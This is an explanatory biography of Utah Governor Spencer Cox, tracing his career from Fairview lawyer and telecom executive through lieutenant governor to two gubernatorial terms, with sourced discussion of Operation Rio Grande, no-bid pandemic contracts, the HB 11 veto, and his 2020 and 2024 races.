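# The career of Spencer Cox, governor of Utah

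## How did a lawyer from a small Utah town become lieutenant governor?

Spencer Cox, a Republican, is the 18th governor of Utah. He took office on January 4, 2021, won a second term in November 2024 and is due to serve until January 2029. He is 51 and comes from Fairview, a farm town of about 1,200 people in Sanpete County, central Utah. He trained as a lawyer and is a former telecommunications executive. In 2023–24 he chaired the National Governors Association (NGA), the bipartisan body of US state and territorial governors. The Utah Governor's Office, in *About Utah Gov. Spencer J. Cox*, describes him as a "recovering attorney" and a national voice on protecting young people from social media. His views on who should regulate artificial intelligence have since drawn national attention too.

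Cox rose in a state dominated by Republicans, where the contest that matters for most offices is the one for the Republican nomination. In *What kind of Republican is Spencer Cox?*, published in Utah Data Points, the Brigham Young University political scientist Adam Brown listed 61 Republicans and 14 Democrats in the 2013 state House. In 2016 the Republican ticket for governor won 67 percent of the vote and the Democratic ticket won 29 percent.

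A candidate can reach a Utah party's primary ballot by winning enough votes from delegates at the party's convention or by collecting enough voters' signatures. Far fewer people vote at the convention than in the primary. Ballotpedia's *Spencer Cox*, an online encyclopedia entry, lists 3,579 votes at the 2020 Republican state convention and 527,178 in the primary that followed. The legislature didn't create the signature option until 2014, so when Cox first ran for the state House in 2012, he needed the delegates' votes.

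The lieutenant governor is Utah's second executive officer. By statute, the lieutenant governor is also the state's chief election officer and the governor's link to the legislature, according to Utah Valley University's short biography of Cox. Gary Herbert, the governor who appointed Cox, was himself lieutenant governor until 2009, when he became governor after Jon Huntsman Jr. resigned to become ambassador to China. Cox got the job through the process used when a lieutenant governor leaves early, in which the governor picks a successor and the state Senate votes on the choice.

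### Law school, a law firm and the way back

Cox grew up on a farm that his family has worked for about 150 years. He earned an associate degree in 1996 from Snow College, a two-year school in Sanpete County, and a bachelor's degree in political science from Utah State University in 1998. He graduated with a perfect 4.0 grade average, and his department named him its student of the year, according to a statement from the governor's office that Fox 13 printed in *Utah's new Lt. Governor announced* (2013).

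Harvard Law School accepted Cox, but he went to Washington and Lee University in Virginia, where he earned his law degree with honors in 2001. "I just knew I was supposed to be there," he told Doug Robinson for a 2014 Deseret News profile.

Cox returned to Utah to clerk for Ted Stewart, a federal district judge, researching cases and helping to draft opinions. He then joined Fabian and Clendenin, a Salt Lake City law firm, and the family settled in the suburb of Kaysville. Robinson writes that he was on track for partnership "after a few years," but the dates leave little time for that, because Cox finished law school in 2001, spent time as a clerk and was back in Fairview in 2003. A later Deseret News profile, *How Spencer Cox, an 'angsty' farm boy, grew up*, describes partnership as still a few years away, which is more plausible.

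The decision to leave started, as the Coxes tell it, with a bumper sticker joking that 99 percent of lawyers give the other 1 percent a bad name. Cox asked his wife, Abby, whether his work made the world a better place. "Absolutely not," she said. They also wanted their three small sons to grow up with farm work but had only a quarter-acre lot. Then Cox's father, Eddie, who managed CentraCom in Fairview, offered him a job there. Other lawyers thought the idea was crazy, but Judge Stewart told him to go, promising a more fulfilling life and more time for his family and community. Stewart was "the only voice saying that," Cox recalled in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Expect Utah Lt. Gov. Spencer Cox to do the unexpected* (2017).

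CentraCom was a rural telephone company that later added internet and television service. Cox's grandfather had bought it in 1919. The family sold it in 2001 but stayed on as managers, so Cox returned to a company that his relatives ran but no longer owned, though people often call it the family business. (Robinson gives the date of the sale but does not name the buyer.) Cox became vice president and general counsel, or chief lawyer, and held the post until 2013.

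The move cost him a quarter of his pay. He also gave up his chance at partnership and a bonus nearly as large as a year's salary at CentraCom. In 2013 he said the company had doubled in size despite the Great Recession.

### City council, mayor, county commission

A small town like Fairview offers a young lawyer a quick way into public office, and Cox's father, Eddie, had already held every local post that Cox went on to hold. Eddie Cox had served eight years on the Fairview city council, one term as mayor and ten years as a Sanpete County commissioner. Cox told Robinson, "If you have political ambitions, you don't move to Fairview." That may well be true of his own motives, but it is less convincing as a description of how political careers work.

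Cox joined the council in 2004, a year after he came back, probably by appointment. Some biographies say that voters elected him, but both Deseret News profiles say he filled a vacancy, and Robinson specifies that the appointment lasted nine months. Voters then elected him mayor and, in 2008, county commissioner, an office he held for four years.

Little has been published about what he did in these jobs. The one concrete episode comes from UtahPolicy's *Herbert Taps Freshman Lawmaker as New Lt. Governor*, in which Herbert said he first noticed Cox during wildfires in central Utah, when the commissioner "worked literally 24-7" to protect residents' property and livestock. Herbert was presenting Cox as his nominee at the time, so his account is hardly neutral. Cox also co-chaired the Governor's Rural Partnership Board with Greg Bell, Herbert's lieutenant governor, and their acquaintance later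 proved very important.

### Nine months in the House

In 2012 Cox ran for the state House in District 58, which included Sanpete and Juab counties. Republican delegates nominated him over David Parrish at the party convention, and he ran unopposed in November.

Cox took his House seat in January 2013 and served for one general session. He was vice-chair of the subcommittee that handles higher education budgets, where Utah State University's lobbyist, Neil Abercrombie, found him "very bright" and careful to understand each side. LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2013) also lists him as the joint House sponsor of a resolution on performance notes, which are statements of what a proposed state program should achieve.

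Cox sponsored a bill on administrative hearings by counties, in which a county officer rather than a court hears a dispute. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 279 Administrative Hearings by Counties* (2013) records its passage in detail. The House passed the bill 73–0 in February. On March 1 the Senate voted it down, 10 to 17, but twenty minutes later senators agreed to reconsider, amended the bill and passed it 18–9. The House rejected the Senate's changes, so the chambers sent the bill to a conference committee to settle their differences. On March 11 both approved the result with one dissenting vote between them, and Herbert signed it on March 26.

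On more contentious matters, Cox voted as a rural Republican might. He supported limits on federal law enforcement on public lands and a bill to let people carry concealed weapons without a permit, which Herbert vetoed, as the Salt Lake Tribune columnist Robert Gehrke recalled in *Who is Utah's new governor*. Cox's votes as a whole put him in the middle of his party, though one session is a small sample. Brown called him "about as run-of-the-mill of a Republican as Utah can produce" after using every recorded vote to score legislators from −100 (most liberal) to +100 (most conservative). Cox scored +28.4, against an average of +28.7 for House Republicans, and the member whose record most resembled his was the majority leader.

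Cox got noticed when he called for the impeachment of John Swallow, the state's attorney general and a fellow Republican, who faced allegations that included influence peddling. In Utah, the House impeaches an official by bringing charges, and the Senate then holds a trial. If two-thirds of the senators vote to convict, they can suspend the official without pay, or remove him and permanently bar him from state office. Utah had never impeached anyone, the public radio station KUER (2013) reported in summer 2013.

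In May 2013 Cox published a long legal analysis on his blog arguing that the House should begin proceedings to determine whether Swallow had lost the public's trust. Greg Janetka's *Freshman state representative named as new Lieutenant Governor of Utah* (2013) reports that he was the first House member to call for impeachment. The post irritated some colleagues. When House Republicans met, several wanted to wait until the criminal investigations had finished. Cox said he was "embarrassed" by members who railed against the federal government and now wanted the "suddenly brilliant" FBI to tell them how to do their constitutional duty, according to KSL's *Lawmakers vote to investigate Swallow; no impeachment planned yet*.

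Cox got about half of what he wanted, as the caucus backed a special session to set up an investigating committee but did not back impeachment. The episode does not seem to have hurt Cox with the governor, who praised the decision to investigate and had said he would fire Swallow if Swallow worked for him.

### Herbert's surprise

On September 16, 2013, Bell announced that he would resign. A real estate project of his had never recovered from the recession, and he needed to earn more than the state paid him. Weeks of speculation followed. Two Deseret News columnists listed more than 30 possible successors without including Cox. The people mentioned for the job included the governor's chief of staff, his budget director, a former state party chairman and the House majority leader.

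Bell suggested Cox instead. By his own account in KSL's *Herbert announces new lieutenant governor*, he asked Herbert more than once, "Now, have you looked at Spencer Cox?" Herbert telephoned Cox, apparently to get his opinion of other candidates, and after Cox had suggested several, the governor said, "What about you?" Cox thought someone was playing a prank on him. He was not even sure that Herbert had known who he was. That seems at odds with the governor's story about the wildfires, but Cox may have impressed Herbert without knowing it. Two days later Herbert asked to meet both Coxes, and they talked for 90 minutes. Herbert offered Cox the job five days after that.

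Herbert announced his choice on October 8. Asked for a comment, the University of Utah political scientist Matthew Burbank said, "I don't know who that is." Herbert said he chose Cox for his service in local government, rural roots, legal ability and business experience. He wanted someone who had held elected office and would work hard, and he planned to have Cox lead his work with the legislature. Legislative leaders had asked for someone who knew their institution, and Cox barely met that request because he was still in his first year as a legislator.

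Accounts differ slightly on whether the Swallow affair played a part in Herbert's choice of Cox. KSL reported that Herbert called Cox's blog post compelling and one of many factors. UtahPolicy reported that the post counted only as evidence of a "bright" legal mind. Either way, Herbert, a Republican, was willing to choose a first-year legislator who had publicly demanded the impeachment of his own party's attorney general. Most people at the Capitol knew Cox mainly for the post.

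Cox nearly turned down the job. It would cut his pay by 44 percent, according to the Tribune, or by half, as he told Robinson. Herbert also told the couple they would have to move to Salt Lake City, which Cox said was probably a deal-breaker. One afternoon he broke down while watching his young daughter walk up from the school bus. He says he was 15 minutes from calling the governor to decline, but he first walked over to his parents' house. They promised to help with the children, and he accepted on the condition that he could live in Fairview and commute.

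Later profiles describe this condition as a daily drive of about 100 miles each way, but Cox's actual demand seems to have been that his family not move, and the commute grew out of that. When he took office, he expected to stay with a relative in Davis County, north of Salt Lake City, during the working week while Abby and the children remained on the farm, KSL reported in *Cox sworn in as new lieutenant governor* (2013). By 2014 he was driving home most nights and spending about one night a week in the city.

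The state Senate confirmed Cox 27–0 on October 16, 2013. Todd Weiler, a Republican senator, told the chamber that he had asked about a dozen House members that spring to name the star of the freshman class, and that Cox was the most common answer. Cox took the oath the same day, at 38, nine and a half months after entering the legislature. His new duties included overseeing the state elections office, which was already investigating whether John Swallow had broken election law.

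## What did he do as lieutenant governor, and how did he win the governorship in 2020?

When Cox became lieutenant governor, he took over an investigation of John Swallow, whose impeachment he had called for as a member of the House. Before Herbert picked Cox, the state had hired the law firm Snell & Wilmer as special counsel to look into an election complaint from the Alliance for a Better Utah, a left-leaning advocacy group. Cox had to decide what to do with the evidence against Swallow.

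Swallow announced his resignation on November 21, 2013, and the elections office published the special counsel's report the next day. The special counsel found probable cause to believe that Swallow had broken campaign disclosure law five times. According to KSL's *Lt. Gov. satisfied with Swallow resignation, won't pursue civil case*, the special counsel concluded that he had left $58,117 of income and his role as manager of two companies off his candidate filings, and that the omissions were "planned and deliberate." Swallow's lawyer pointed out to FOX 13 that probable cause is a low standard and dismissed the report as "more of an advocacy piece."

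The special counsel recommended sending the case to a judge, who could void Swallow's election and declare the office vacant. Cox declined, arguing that Swallow's resignation had already achieved the remedy the law provided and that a court case would take six months and cost more than $200,000. KUER's *Lt. Governor's Report Claims Swallow Violated Election Law* quotes the state's elections director as saying the investigation had cost about that much. Cox added that the special counsel had made its recommendation before Swallow resigned and now agreed with Cox's decision. He passed the report to the county prosecutors and House members who were running their own inquiries.

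The alliance's director, Maryann Martindale, objected that Cox had made "an inside decision about what the statute meant" when a judge should have made it. The state Democratic chairman, Jim Dabakis, went further, arguing that Swallow had never been lawfully elected and that voters, not Republican officials, should therefore choose his replacement. Cox called this "Jedi mind tricks." Cox's reading of the statute is hard to fault if removal was the only remedy, but Martindale also had a point, because without a hearing no court tested the findings or Swallow's denials. In 2017 a jury acquitted Swallow of criminal corruption charges.

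### Elections and the Orlando speech

Cox's less publicized duties included supervising elections while Utah's counties moved from polling places to voting by mail. He also continued the rural development work he had begun before his appointment. In November 2016 he faced voters statewide for the first time, as Herbert's running mate, because candidates for governor and lieutenant governor run on one ticket. They easily beat the Democrat Mike Weinholtz, a former health care executive.

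By then Cox had a national audience. In June 2016 a gunman killed 49 people at a gay nightclub in Orlando, Florida, and an LGBT group held a vigil in Salt Lake City the following evening. Deseret News reported that Dabakis, then a state senator, invited Cox to speak. Cox apologized for mistreating schoolmates in his small town who he later realized were gay. His voice nearly broke, according to KPBS's *Utah Lt. Governor Apologizes For Past Attitude Toward Gay People* (2016). "Over the intervening years, my heart has changed," he said. He also asked Utahns whether their feelings about the killings had changed when they learned the victims were in a gay bar. If so, he told them, "we're doing something wrong."

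Associated Press' *Utah official's speech resonates* reported that the television journalist Dan Rather and Hillary Clinton both shared Cox's words. Cox had announced no policy in the speech. It spread because he was a Republican official in one of the most Republican states and because he talked about his own conduct.

### Operation Rio Grande

In the summer of 2017, Herbert gave Cox his hardest assignment, coordinating the response to an open-air drug market that had grown up around the state's largest homeless shelter, in the Rio Grande neighborhood of downtown Salt Lake City. After several violent deaths there, Greg Hughes, the speaker of the state House, raised the possibility of calling in the National Guard. State, county and city leaders clashed when they met. Herbert and Cox decided that somebody had to "wrangle this together," and Cox left the meeting with the job. He recalled to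 The Salt Lake Tribune that he told his family he was now responsible for "the greatest humanitarian crisis we have in the state."

Operation Rio Grande began on August 14, 2017, and was estimated to cost $67 million over two years. Under the plan, police would first restore order, and the state and its partners would then expand treatment for addiction and mental illness and help people into jobs and housing. Cox asked reporters not to call it a crackdown and promised "surgical" policing aimed at "the worst of the worst."

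Crime in the neighborhood did fall. The ACLU of Utah, the operation's most persistent critic, accepted this but asked whether the trouble had moved to other neighborhoods and whether the gains would last without constant patrols. The arrests, however, bore little resemblance to Cox's description. Officers had made more than 7,200 arrests by August 2019, only a fifth of them for felonies, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Greg Hughes and Spencer Cox, facing off in governor’s race, at odds* (2020). The ACLU counted 1,215 arrests in the first 35 days, 26 percent of them solely for low-level offenses such as jaywalking, camping or carrying an open container of alcohol, according to KSL's *ACLU says Operation Rio Grande created ‘long-term damage’*. By the summer of 2019, 174 people had entered treatment through a special drug court and 246 had found jobs.

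The Salt Lake Tribune's *Nearly 80% of the money budgeted for Operation Rio Grande was used* (2020) traced $55.3 million in new state and local money. Police, jails and courts got $43.9 million of it, or nearly 80 percent, and housing, shelter and treatment got about $9.9 million. But in 2017 the federal government approved a change to Utah's Medicaid program that extended coverage to thousands of poor and chronically homeless adults. The change brought nearly $72 million into Salt Lake County in less than two years, and the county went from 170 treatment beds to more than 500. The county's behavioral health director said the main obstacle became a shortage of staff rather than money. Critics who cite the 80 percent figure are right about what Utah's governments chose to fund, but the figure understates the treatment available. Their criticism is stronger on housing, which the operation did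 little to address, as Bitterroot's *Salt Lake Fought Crime and Drugs for its Homeless Population* (2019) argued.

It is harder to say whether the operation reduced homelessness. In *A Performance Audit of Utah's Homeless Services* (2018), the Utah Office of the Legislative Auditor General praised it for setting baselines and measuring progress but did not judge its results. An audit supervisor called it "kind of a template" for the state in KSL NewsRadio's *No way to know if $100 million spent fighting homelessness has had* (2018). The auditors were much less impressed by the State Homeless Coordinating Committee, which Cox chaired. It had no current strategic plan or set of measurable goals, and the state's data were too poor to show which housing programs worked. Cox replied that he and Hughes had wanted the audit because they had the same doubts about the data, but he insisted, "We know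 we're helping people."

Auditors later found that the number of people sleeping outside had tripled between 2016 and 2020, Deseret News (2021) reported. That is a poor outcome, but it doesn't show how many people would have been outside without the operation. Erin Mendenhall, who became the city's mayor, concluded that a campaign with an end date could not bring long-term gains. Cox has defended the operation with few qualifications. In 2020 he said that the ACLU was wrong, that many of the criminals had been preying on homeless people, and that "we gave people opportunities and alternatives."

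### The pandemic contracts

Herbert announced a coronavirus task force on March 2, 2020, and Cox led it. He had been running for governor since the previous May. Utah law lets agencies skip normal competitive bidding in an emergency, and the state spent roughly $100 million that way over the next few months. Most of it bought masks, gloves and other protective equipment. The trouble came from a few smaller deals that the Governor's Office of Management and Budget had arranged:

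- TestUtah was a testing program that technology entrepreneurs first pitched as a charitable effort. It became a set of state contracts led by Nomi Health, a Utah company with no experience of testing for disease.
- Healthy Together was a phone app from a company called Twenty. Its location tracking was supposed to help health workers trace the contacts of infected people.
- The state also ordered $800,000 worth of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some people hoped would treat Covid-19. It later canceled the order and got a full refund.

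The legislature's auditors published a quick review of $97.3 million of the spending on September 15, 2020. The elected state auditor, John Dougall, followed on September 30 with a 33-page review of the response, on which the state had spent more than $108 million. His review covered purchases between March 6 and May 7, according to Utah Office of the State Auditor's *Office of the State Auditor Releases Limited Review of State Emergency Procurements* (2020). Dougall, a Republican, had run for lieutenant governor that spring on a ticket that lost to Cox at the party convention, but his main criticisms of the process match those of the legislature's auditors.

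Both reviews mainly criticized the process. KSL's *'Poor' state communication clouded Utah’s no-bid COVID-19 tech contracts, report says* reported that the legislature's auditors found no breach of procurement law. But state health experts had little part in negotiating either TestUtah or the app, and the budget office changed one vendor's priorities without telling other agencies, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2020). Dougall's staff noted that a state task force had recommended stockpiling protective equipment in 2007, yet by early March 2020 local health systems had only a day or two of supplies. Herbert did not activate the state's unified emergency command until March 26, nearly three weeks after declaring an emergency. Officials often approved contracts verbally, and the governor's office could not produce any written comparison of vendors. The auditors also could not establish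 who had approved the hydroxychloroquine order, and Dougall told FOX 13 that "it doesn't look like anyone actually authorized that purchase."

The auditors' findings on prices were mixed. Nomi's first contracts cost $7.6 million for 60 days and assumed 3,000 tests a day, or about $44 a test. TestUtah sites averaged only about 540 a day. Because the state paid a flat rate, each test cost $235, while established services charged $125 or less. The auditors did not assess the accuracy of the tests, which was also in dispute. They found no meaningful cost analysis behind the app contract, which was worth about $6.3 million. Only 200 users had agreed to location tracking before the state switched it off in July, according to StateScoop's *Utah’s troubled COVID-19 tech contracts could spur procurement reform*, and another Utah company had offered a contact tracing app for free. But the auditors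 thought that the price of the hydroxychloroquine and even the wish to stockpile it were reasonable, although some of the state's own health officials had objected.

Dougall's staff also raised concerns about favoritism, writing that the budget office had "steered" contracts to companies associated with Silicon Slopes, a nonprofit that promotes Utah's technology industry. A footnote said that Herbert and Cox both had "a relatively close relationship" with the group and some of its members. The auditors added that this caused particular concern, "especially at the approval of the governor."

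That footnote is the most direct criticism of Cox in press accounts of the review. Deseret News reported that the auditors blamed no single person, and they did not find that Cox had chosen a vendor, approved a contract or gained from one. They also found that the testing effort had not been coordinated with his task force. This helps Cox on the question of who made the deals, but it reflects less well on him as head of the task force, since some of the most expensive decisions of the early response bypassed it.

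Cox had addressed the criticism in a primary debate on June 1, before either review came out. He said that "the only people playing politics with this disease" were his rivals, though he conceded that the state could have done some things differently. Afterward he told reporters that Herbert had been in charge from the start and that his own role was organizational, according to KSL's *'Politicization' of Utah’s COVID-19 response splits GOP gubernatorial contenders*. When Dougall published his findings, Cox gave no separate reply. His campaign referred questions to his state office, which pointed to a joint statement about the state's wish to improve.

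Governor Herbert's chief of staff, Justin Harding, wrote that relationships with companies "did not influence the award of contracts" and that staff had made their recommendations independently. He defended the use of familiar vendors, saying that other states had paid strangers for goods that never arrived, while Utah "received every good it purchased." Harding agreed that the unified command should have started sooner and that communication had been poor. He disagreed about stockpiling, arguing that masks expire and that replacing them could cost about $25 million every five years (The Salt Lake Tribune, *State auditors say Utah did ‘not adequately anticipate or prepare’ for COVID-19*). Herbert blamed the "fog of war," according to the Utah Debate Commission (2020).

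Opponents also pointed to campaign money. Two technology companies involved in the response, Domo and Qualtrics, had given a combined $40,000 to Herbert's political action committee in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the committee gave $50,000 to Cox's campaign. But the companies donated before Cox was a candidate, and there was no direct evidence that they meant the money for him, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Opponents of Spencer Cox wait for audit of no-bid contracts* (2020). (The newspaper disclosed that the chairman of its board was a brother of Jon Huntsman Jr., one of Cox's opponents.)

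The dispute led the legislature to change the law, requiring the governor to inform it of any emergency contract above $2 million (Bean and Langley 2020, *State Legislative Oversight of Emergency Contracts Related to COVID-19*).

### A four-way primary

Republicans voted in the primary on June 30, 2020, before either review was available. Cox's main opponent was Huntsman, the former governor and, more recently, ambassador to Russia. Hughes ran as the most conservative candidate and claimed much of the credit for Operation Rio Grande. Thomas Wright, a former state party chairman, ran as a businessman from outside government.

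Delegates and primary voters saw the candidates very differently. At the April convention, Huntsman won only 315 votes in the first round and was soon eliminated. Cox beat Hughes by 55 percent to 45 in the last round, and both advanced to the primary. Huntsman and Wright qualified by gathering signatures. Without that option, Cox would not have faced Huntsman in the primary, which was the closest contest of his career.

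| Candidate | Convention votes, first round | Primary votes | Primary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer Cox | 1,081 | 190,565 | 36.15% |
| Jon Huntsman Jr. | 315 | 184,246 | 34.95% |
| Greg Hughes | 663 | 110,835 | 21.02% |
| Thomas Wright | 489 | 41,532 | 7.88% |

Cox won by 6,319 votes, or 1.2 percent of the total. Utah has no runoff, so a plurality was enough, and nearly 64 percent of primary voters chose someone else. Because each voter could mark only one name, this doesn't show that a majority opposed Cox. Hughes and Wright received 152,367 votes between them. If all of those voters had had to choose between the top two, Huntsman would have needed just over 52 percent of them to win, which he might have got. Delegates ranked the candidates at the convention, and Cox gained support as others dropped out, but Huntsman was already out by then, and delegates are a small and unusual group.

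Some Democrats, including Dabakis, had registered as Republicans to vote in the closed primary. Hughes called this "brazen" and said they were trying to stop him. With a margin this small, their votes could have affected the outcome, but we can't tell from the totals which of the other three candidates they helped.

Cox was also the state's chief election officer during his own race. His office supervised the election system, while county clerks handled and counted the ballots. Any lieutenant governor can face this conflict of interest, because Utah law lets them run for other offices. The 1.2 percent margin makes the arrangement look worse, but it isn't evidence that Cox misused his position. At the June debate, his rivals were angrier about the task force than about his election role. Huntsman said the task force gave the governor's office a "bully pulpit" while everyone else was stuck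 at home.

Huntsman considered a write-in campaign for November and said that evidence of impropriety in the state's pandemic response might have justified one. The filing deadline was August 31, and Dougall had not finished. Huntsman announced on August 28 that he would not run.

Chris Peterson, the Democratic nominee and a law professor at the University of Utah, criticized the contracts. He said the administration's mistakes had caused deaths and cost money, and blamed "cronyism and one-party government." He and Cox also made an advertisement together calling for civility. On November 3, Cox and his running mate, the state senator Deidre Henderson, won 918,754 votes to Peterson's 442,754, or 63 percent to 30. Their share was about four points lower than Herbert and Cox's in 2016. Utah had not had a Democratic governor since January 1985.

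## How has he governed Utah, and what has he done nationally?

When Cox took office in January 2021, Republicans held more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers of the legislature. A Utah governor can veto any bill, or any part of a budget bill, but a two-thirds vote in each chamber overrides the veto. So for nearly six years, Cox's own party could pass laws without his approval whenever its members voted together. This makes his record harder to interpret, because a governor who expects to be overridden has less reason to object.

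Cox has responded by getting involved early. Derek Miller, Herbert's former chief of staff, told The Salt Lake Tribune (*GOP losses in the Utah Legislature mean more power for Gov. Cox*, 2026) that Herbert tended to let legislators finish a bill before deciding whether to sign it, while Cox, a former legislator, joins in the dealmaking.

### Taxes, water, schools and housing

The Utah Governor's Office credits Cox with cutting $1.1 billion in taxes in his first term. It also lists major changes to water law, record education funding, universal school choice and money for affordable housing. Cox needed the legislature for all of this, so he shares the credit with it.

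Utah's 2023 school choice law offered every family up to $8,000 a year in public money per student for private school or home schooling. Legislators put these scholarships in the same bill as a raise of about $6,000 in teachers' pay and benefits, so nobody could vote for the raise alone.

Utah has done a lot about water and housing but has not yet solved either problem. Cox said in November 2026 that the state had made "tremendous strides" on saving the Great Salt Lake, but the lake's water levels were still falling, according to Vandenack's *Gov. Cox says Great Salt Lake, housing, social media will be priorities* (2026). At the same news conference, Cox said he was "still very worried about the price of housing." He cited a report that young adults in Utah were more likely to own homes than those almost anywhere else, but he didn't expect that to last unless prices came down.

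For his second term Cox published a plan called "Built Here," with targets for 2029. His office reported on the first year in *Gov. Cox marks one-year anniversary of “Built Here” strategic plan* (2026):

| Measure | Target by 2029 | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care providers in rural counties | Up 5% | Up 6.4% (76 providers) |
| Drug-related deaths | Down 25% | Down 9.4% |
| Transportation safety index | Up 10% | Up 9.8% |

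These are good numbers, but Utah met or nearly met two four-year targets in one year, so it may have set them too low. It is also hard to separate the effect of policy from luck after only one year. Housing isn't among the highlights, although Cox named it and energy as priorities after his re-election.

In August 2026, Utah came first in a ranking of states by Advancing American Freedom, former vice president Mike Pence's organization. The ranking used 29 measures, including life expectancy and volunteering. Cox celebrated the result but said he couldn't take credit for it because it reflected who Utahns are rather than public policy, Keith reported in *Gov. Cox highlights Utah's latest win in speech to Utah leaders* (2026).

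### The veto that failed

HB 11, a March 2022 bill on transgender students in school sports, was the clearest test of Cox's power. Legislators and LGBTQ advocates had spent a year negotiating a compromise under which a state commission would decide whether individual transgender students could play. Cox supported it, but social conservatives and the advocacy group Equality Utah did not. Less than four hours before the session was due to end, legislators introduced a complete ban on transgender girls in girls' sports, according to Whitehurst and Metz's *Utah’s Republican governor becomes latest to veto transgender sports ban* (2022).

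Cox immediately promised a veto and issued it on March 22 with a five-page letter. He wrote that four of Utah's 75,000 high school athletes were transgender and one of them played girls' sports. (Whitehurst and Metz give the total as 85,000.) "Rarely has so much fear and anger been directed at so few," he wrote. He also cited figures that 86 percent of transgender youth report suicidality and 56 percent have attempted suicide, and argued that even a little acceptance could reduce the danger.

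Cox also gave practical reasons in the letter. The public had had no chance to comment on the ban, and he expected lawsuits that would bankrupt the state's high school athletics association and cost school districts millions of dollars. He admitted that he struggled to understand the subject and found the science conflicting. He also wrote that signing the bill would be politically "much easier and better" for him, Deseret News reported.

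Kera Birkeland, the Republican who sponsored the bill in the House, replied, "This is not about a number at all." She said that women's sports should be for people who are "biologically born and identify as female." The Senate sponsor, Curt Bramble, pointed to differences in muscle mass, bone density and lung capacity. Other supporters of bans argued that more transgender athletes would join girls' competitions and might eventually dominate them. Birkeland had once preferred the commission herself, but she changed her mind partly because transgender people disliked the idea of officials scrutinizing a few children.

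Cox's numbers are strong evidence against the claim that Utah had an urgent problem, especially since nobody had publicly complained that the four students had an unfair advantage. They do less to counter Birkeland's argument, because she wanted a rule on principle, even if there were no transgender athletes. The suicide figures show how vulnerable these young people are, but not how much a sports ban would add to the risk.

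The bill had originally passed with less than two-thirds support, but within three days of the veto its backers won over enough colleagues to override it. On March 25 the House voted 56–18 to override, with one member absent (Allen, 2022), and the Senate followed by 21–8 (Storie, 2022). An override takes 50 votes in the House and 20 in the Senate, so the veto would have stood if two senators had switched sides.

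Expecting to lose, Cox had called a special session for the same afternoon to deal with the legal costs that schools might face. Bramble said legislators were discussing about $500,000 for this. He also expected courts to block the ban, and Cox's opponents had written a clause into the bill that provided for a commission if that happened. A state judge did block the ban that August, and the commission took over, which for a time gave Utah roughly the policy Cox had wanted.

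By November 2026, Cox had vetoed 20 of nearly 3,400 bills, about 0.6 percent, and legislators had overridden only his veto of HB 11. He was less secure than that record suggests. He says he vetoed selectively because he knew lawmakers could override him on many issues, according to Beal-Cvetko's *Will the GOP losses in the Utah House lead to more vetoes* (2026).

### Is he a moderate?

People often call Cox a moderate Republican, and the HB 11 veto is the best evidence for this. In June 2022 he also proclaimed LGBTQ+ Pride Month and said he was open to discussing a "red flag" law, which would let a court temporarily take guns from someone it considered dangerous. In 2023 he signed a bill that wrote Utah's ban on conversion therapy, the attempt to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, into statute.

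The rest of his record is plainly conservative:

- **Guns.** In February 2021 he signed a law letting people carry firearms in public without a permit, much like the bill he had backed as a legislator.
- **Abortion.** He opposes it except in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life. In March 2023 he signed a bill to ban abortion clinics and require hospitals to perform the procedure. A judge temporarily blocked the law a day before it was due to take effect.
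- **Transgender minors.** In January 2023, ten months after the HB 11 veto, he signed a ban on gender-affirming surgery for patients under 18.
- **Fluoride.** In March 2025 he made Utah the first state to ban adding fluoride to public water. Major medical and dental associations support fluoridation as a way to prevent tooth decay.

The threat of an override may explain some of these signatures. Cox says he signed some bills that he would veto if the new legislature passed them again. But a Utah governor can also let a bill become law without signing it, as Cox did with two bills in March 2024, so when he signed, he usually had another way to show that he disagreed.

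He has also moved to the right on LGBTQ issues, the subject that first made him look moderate. In June 2024 he said that his earlier Pride Month declarations had created "division and hurt," and he declared June 2026 "Fidelity Month," built around God, marriage, family, country and community. The laws he has signed are much less moderate than his manner or his early approach to LGBTQ issues.

### Disagree Better

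Cox would probably say that his manner matters most. He chaired the National Governors Association from July 2023 to July 2024 and chose "Disagree Better" as his theme. The association's *Gov. Spencer Cox* gives the full title as "Disagree Better: Healthy Conflict for Better Policy." The campaign asked people to keep arguing, but without contempt. Cox and Jared Polis, the Colorado Democrat who succeeded him as chair, were among the governors from opposing parties who recorded short videos together.

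The model was an advertisement Cox had made in 2020 with Chris Peterson, his Democratic opponent. The two men stood side by side, said they could debate without degrading each other, and promised to accept the result of that year's presidential election.

In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested the Utah advertisement and 24 other short treatments on 32,059 Americans. The study was part of the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a competition to find ways of reducing partisan hostility. Many of the treatments made people dislike the other party less. The most effective of these showed sympathetic people with different politics or stressed an identity that both sides shared. Fewer treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, and the most effective of those corrected false beliefs about the other side or warned that democracy could collapse.

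This is decent support for Cox's basic idea that a short message can soften people's feelings about their opponents, but much weaker support for a national campaign. The participants had agreed to take part in a study and gave one message their full attention, whereas voters see a civil advertisement among hundreds of hostile ones. The experiment also measured ordinary people's attitudes, but Cox needed to change politicians' behavior too.

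### The 2024 election

When Cox ran for a second term, many conservatives held his veto of HB 11 and his opposition to Trump against him. Delegates booed him at the state Republican convention in April 2024, and in the final round they chose Phil Lyman, a state representative, over him by 67.5 percent to 32.5 percent. Cox had won the convention vote four years earlier.

Only the signatures he had collected kept him in the race, and he faced Lyman again in the June primary:

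| Contest | Cox | Lyman | Brian King (Democrat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican convention, final round | 32.46% | 67.54% | — |
| Republican primary | 54.40% | 45.60% | — |
| General election | 52.89% | 13.57% (write-in) | 28.46% |

About 3,700 delegates voted in the last round of the convention, and about 427,000 people voted in the primary. Cox won the primary by 37,525 votes, a comfortable margin but a small one for a sitting governor.

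Lyman refused to concede and sued, arguing that the convention had the right to choose the nominee and that the primary was therefore illegal. The Utah Supreme Court rejected the argument. Lyman then ran as a write-in candidate and won 200,551 votes.

Cox's share of the vote in November was ten points lower than in 2020, and the lowest for a Republican candidate for governor since 1992. But the Democratic candidate, King, a state representative and former leader of the House Democrats, did slightly worse than Peterson had. Cox and Lyman together took 66.5 percent, almost exactly what the Herbert–Cox ticket won in 2016. Some of Lyman's supporters might otherwise have stayed home, but judging by these totals, Cox seems to have lost support mostly to his right.

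### From "resign" to endorsement

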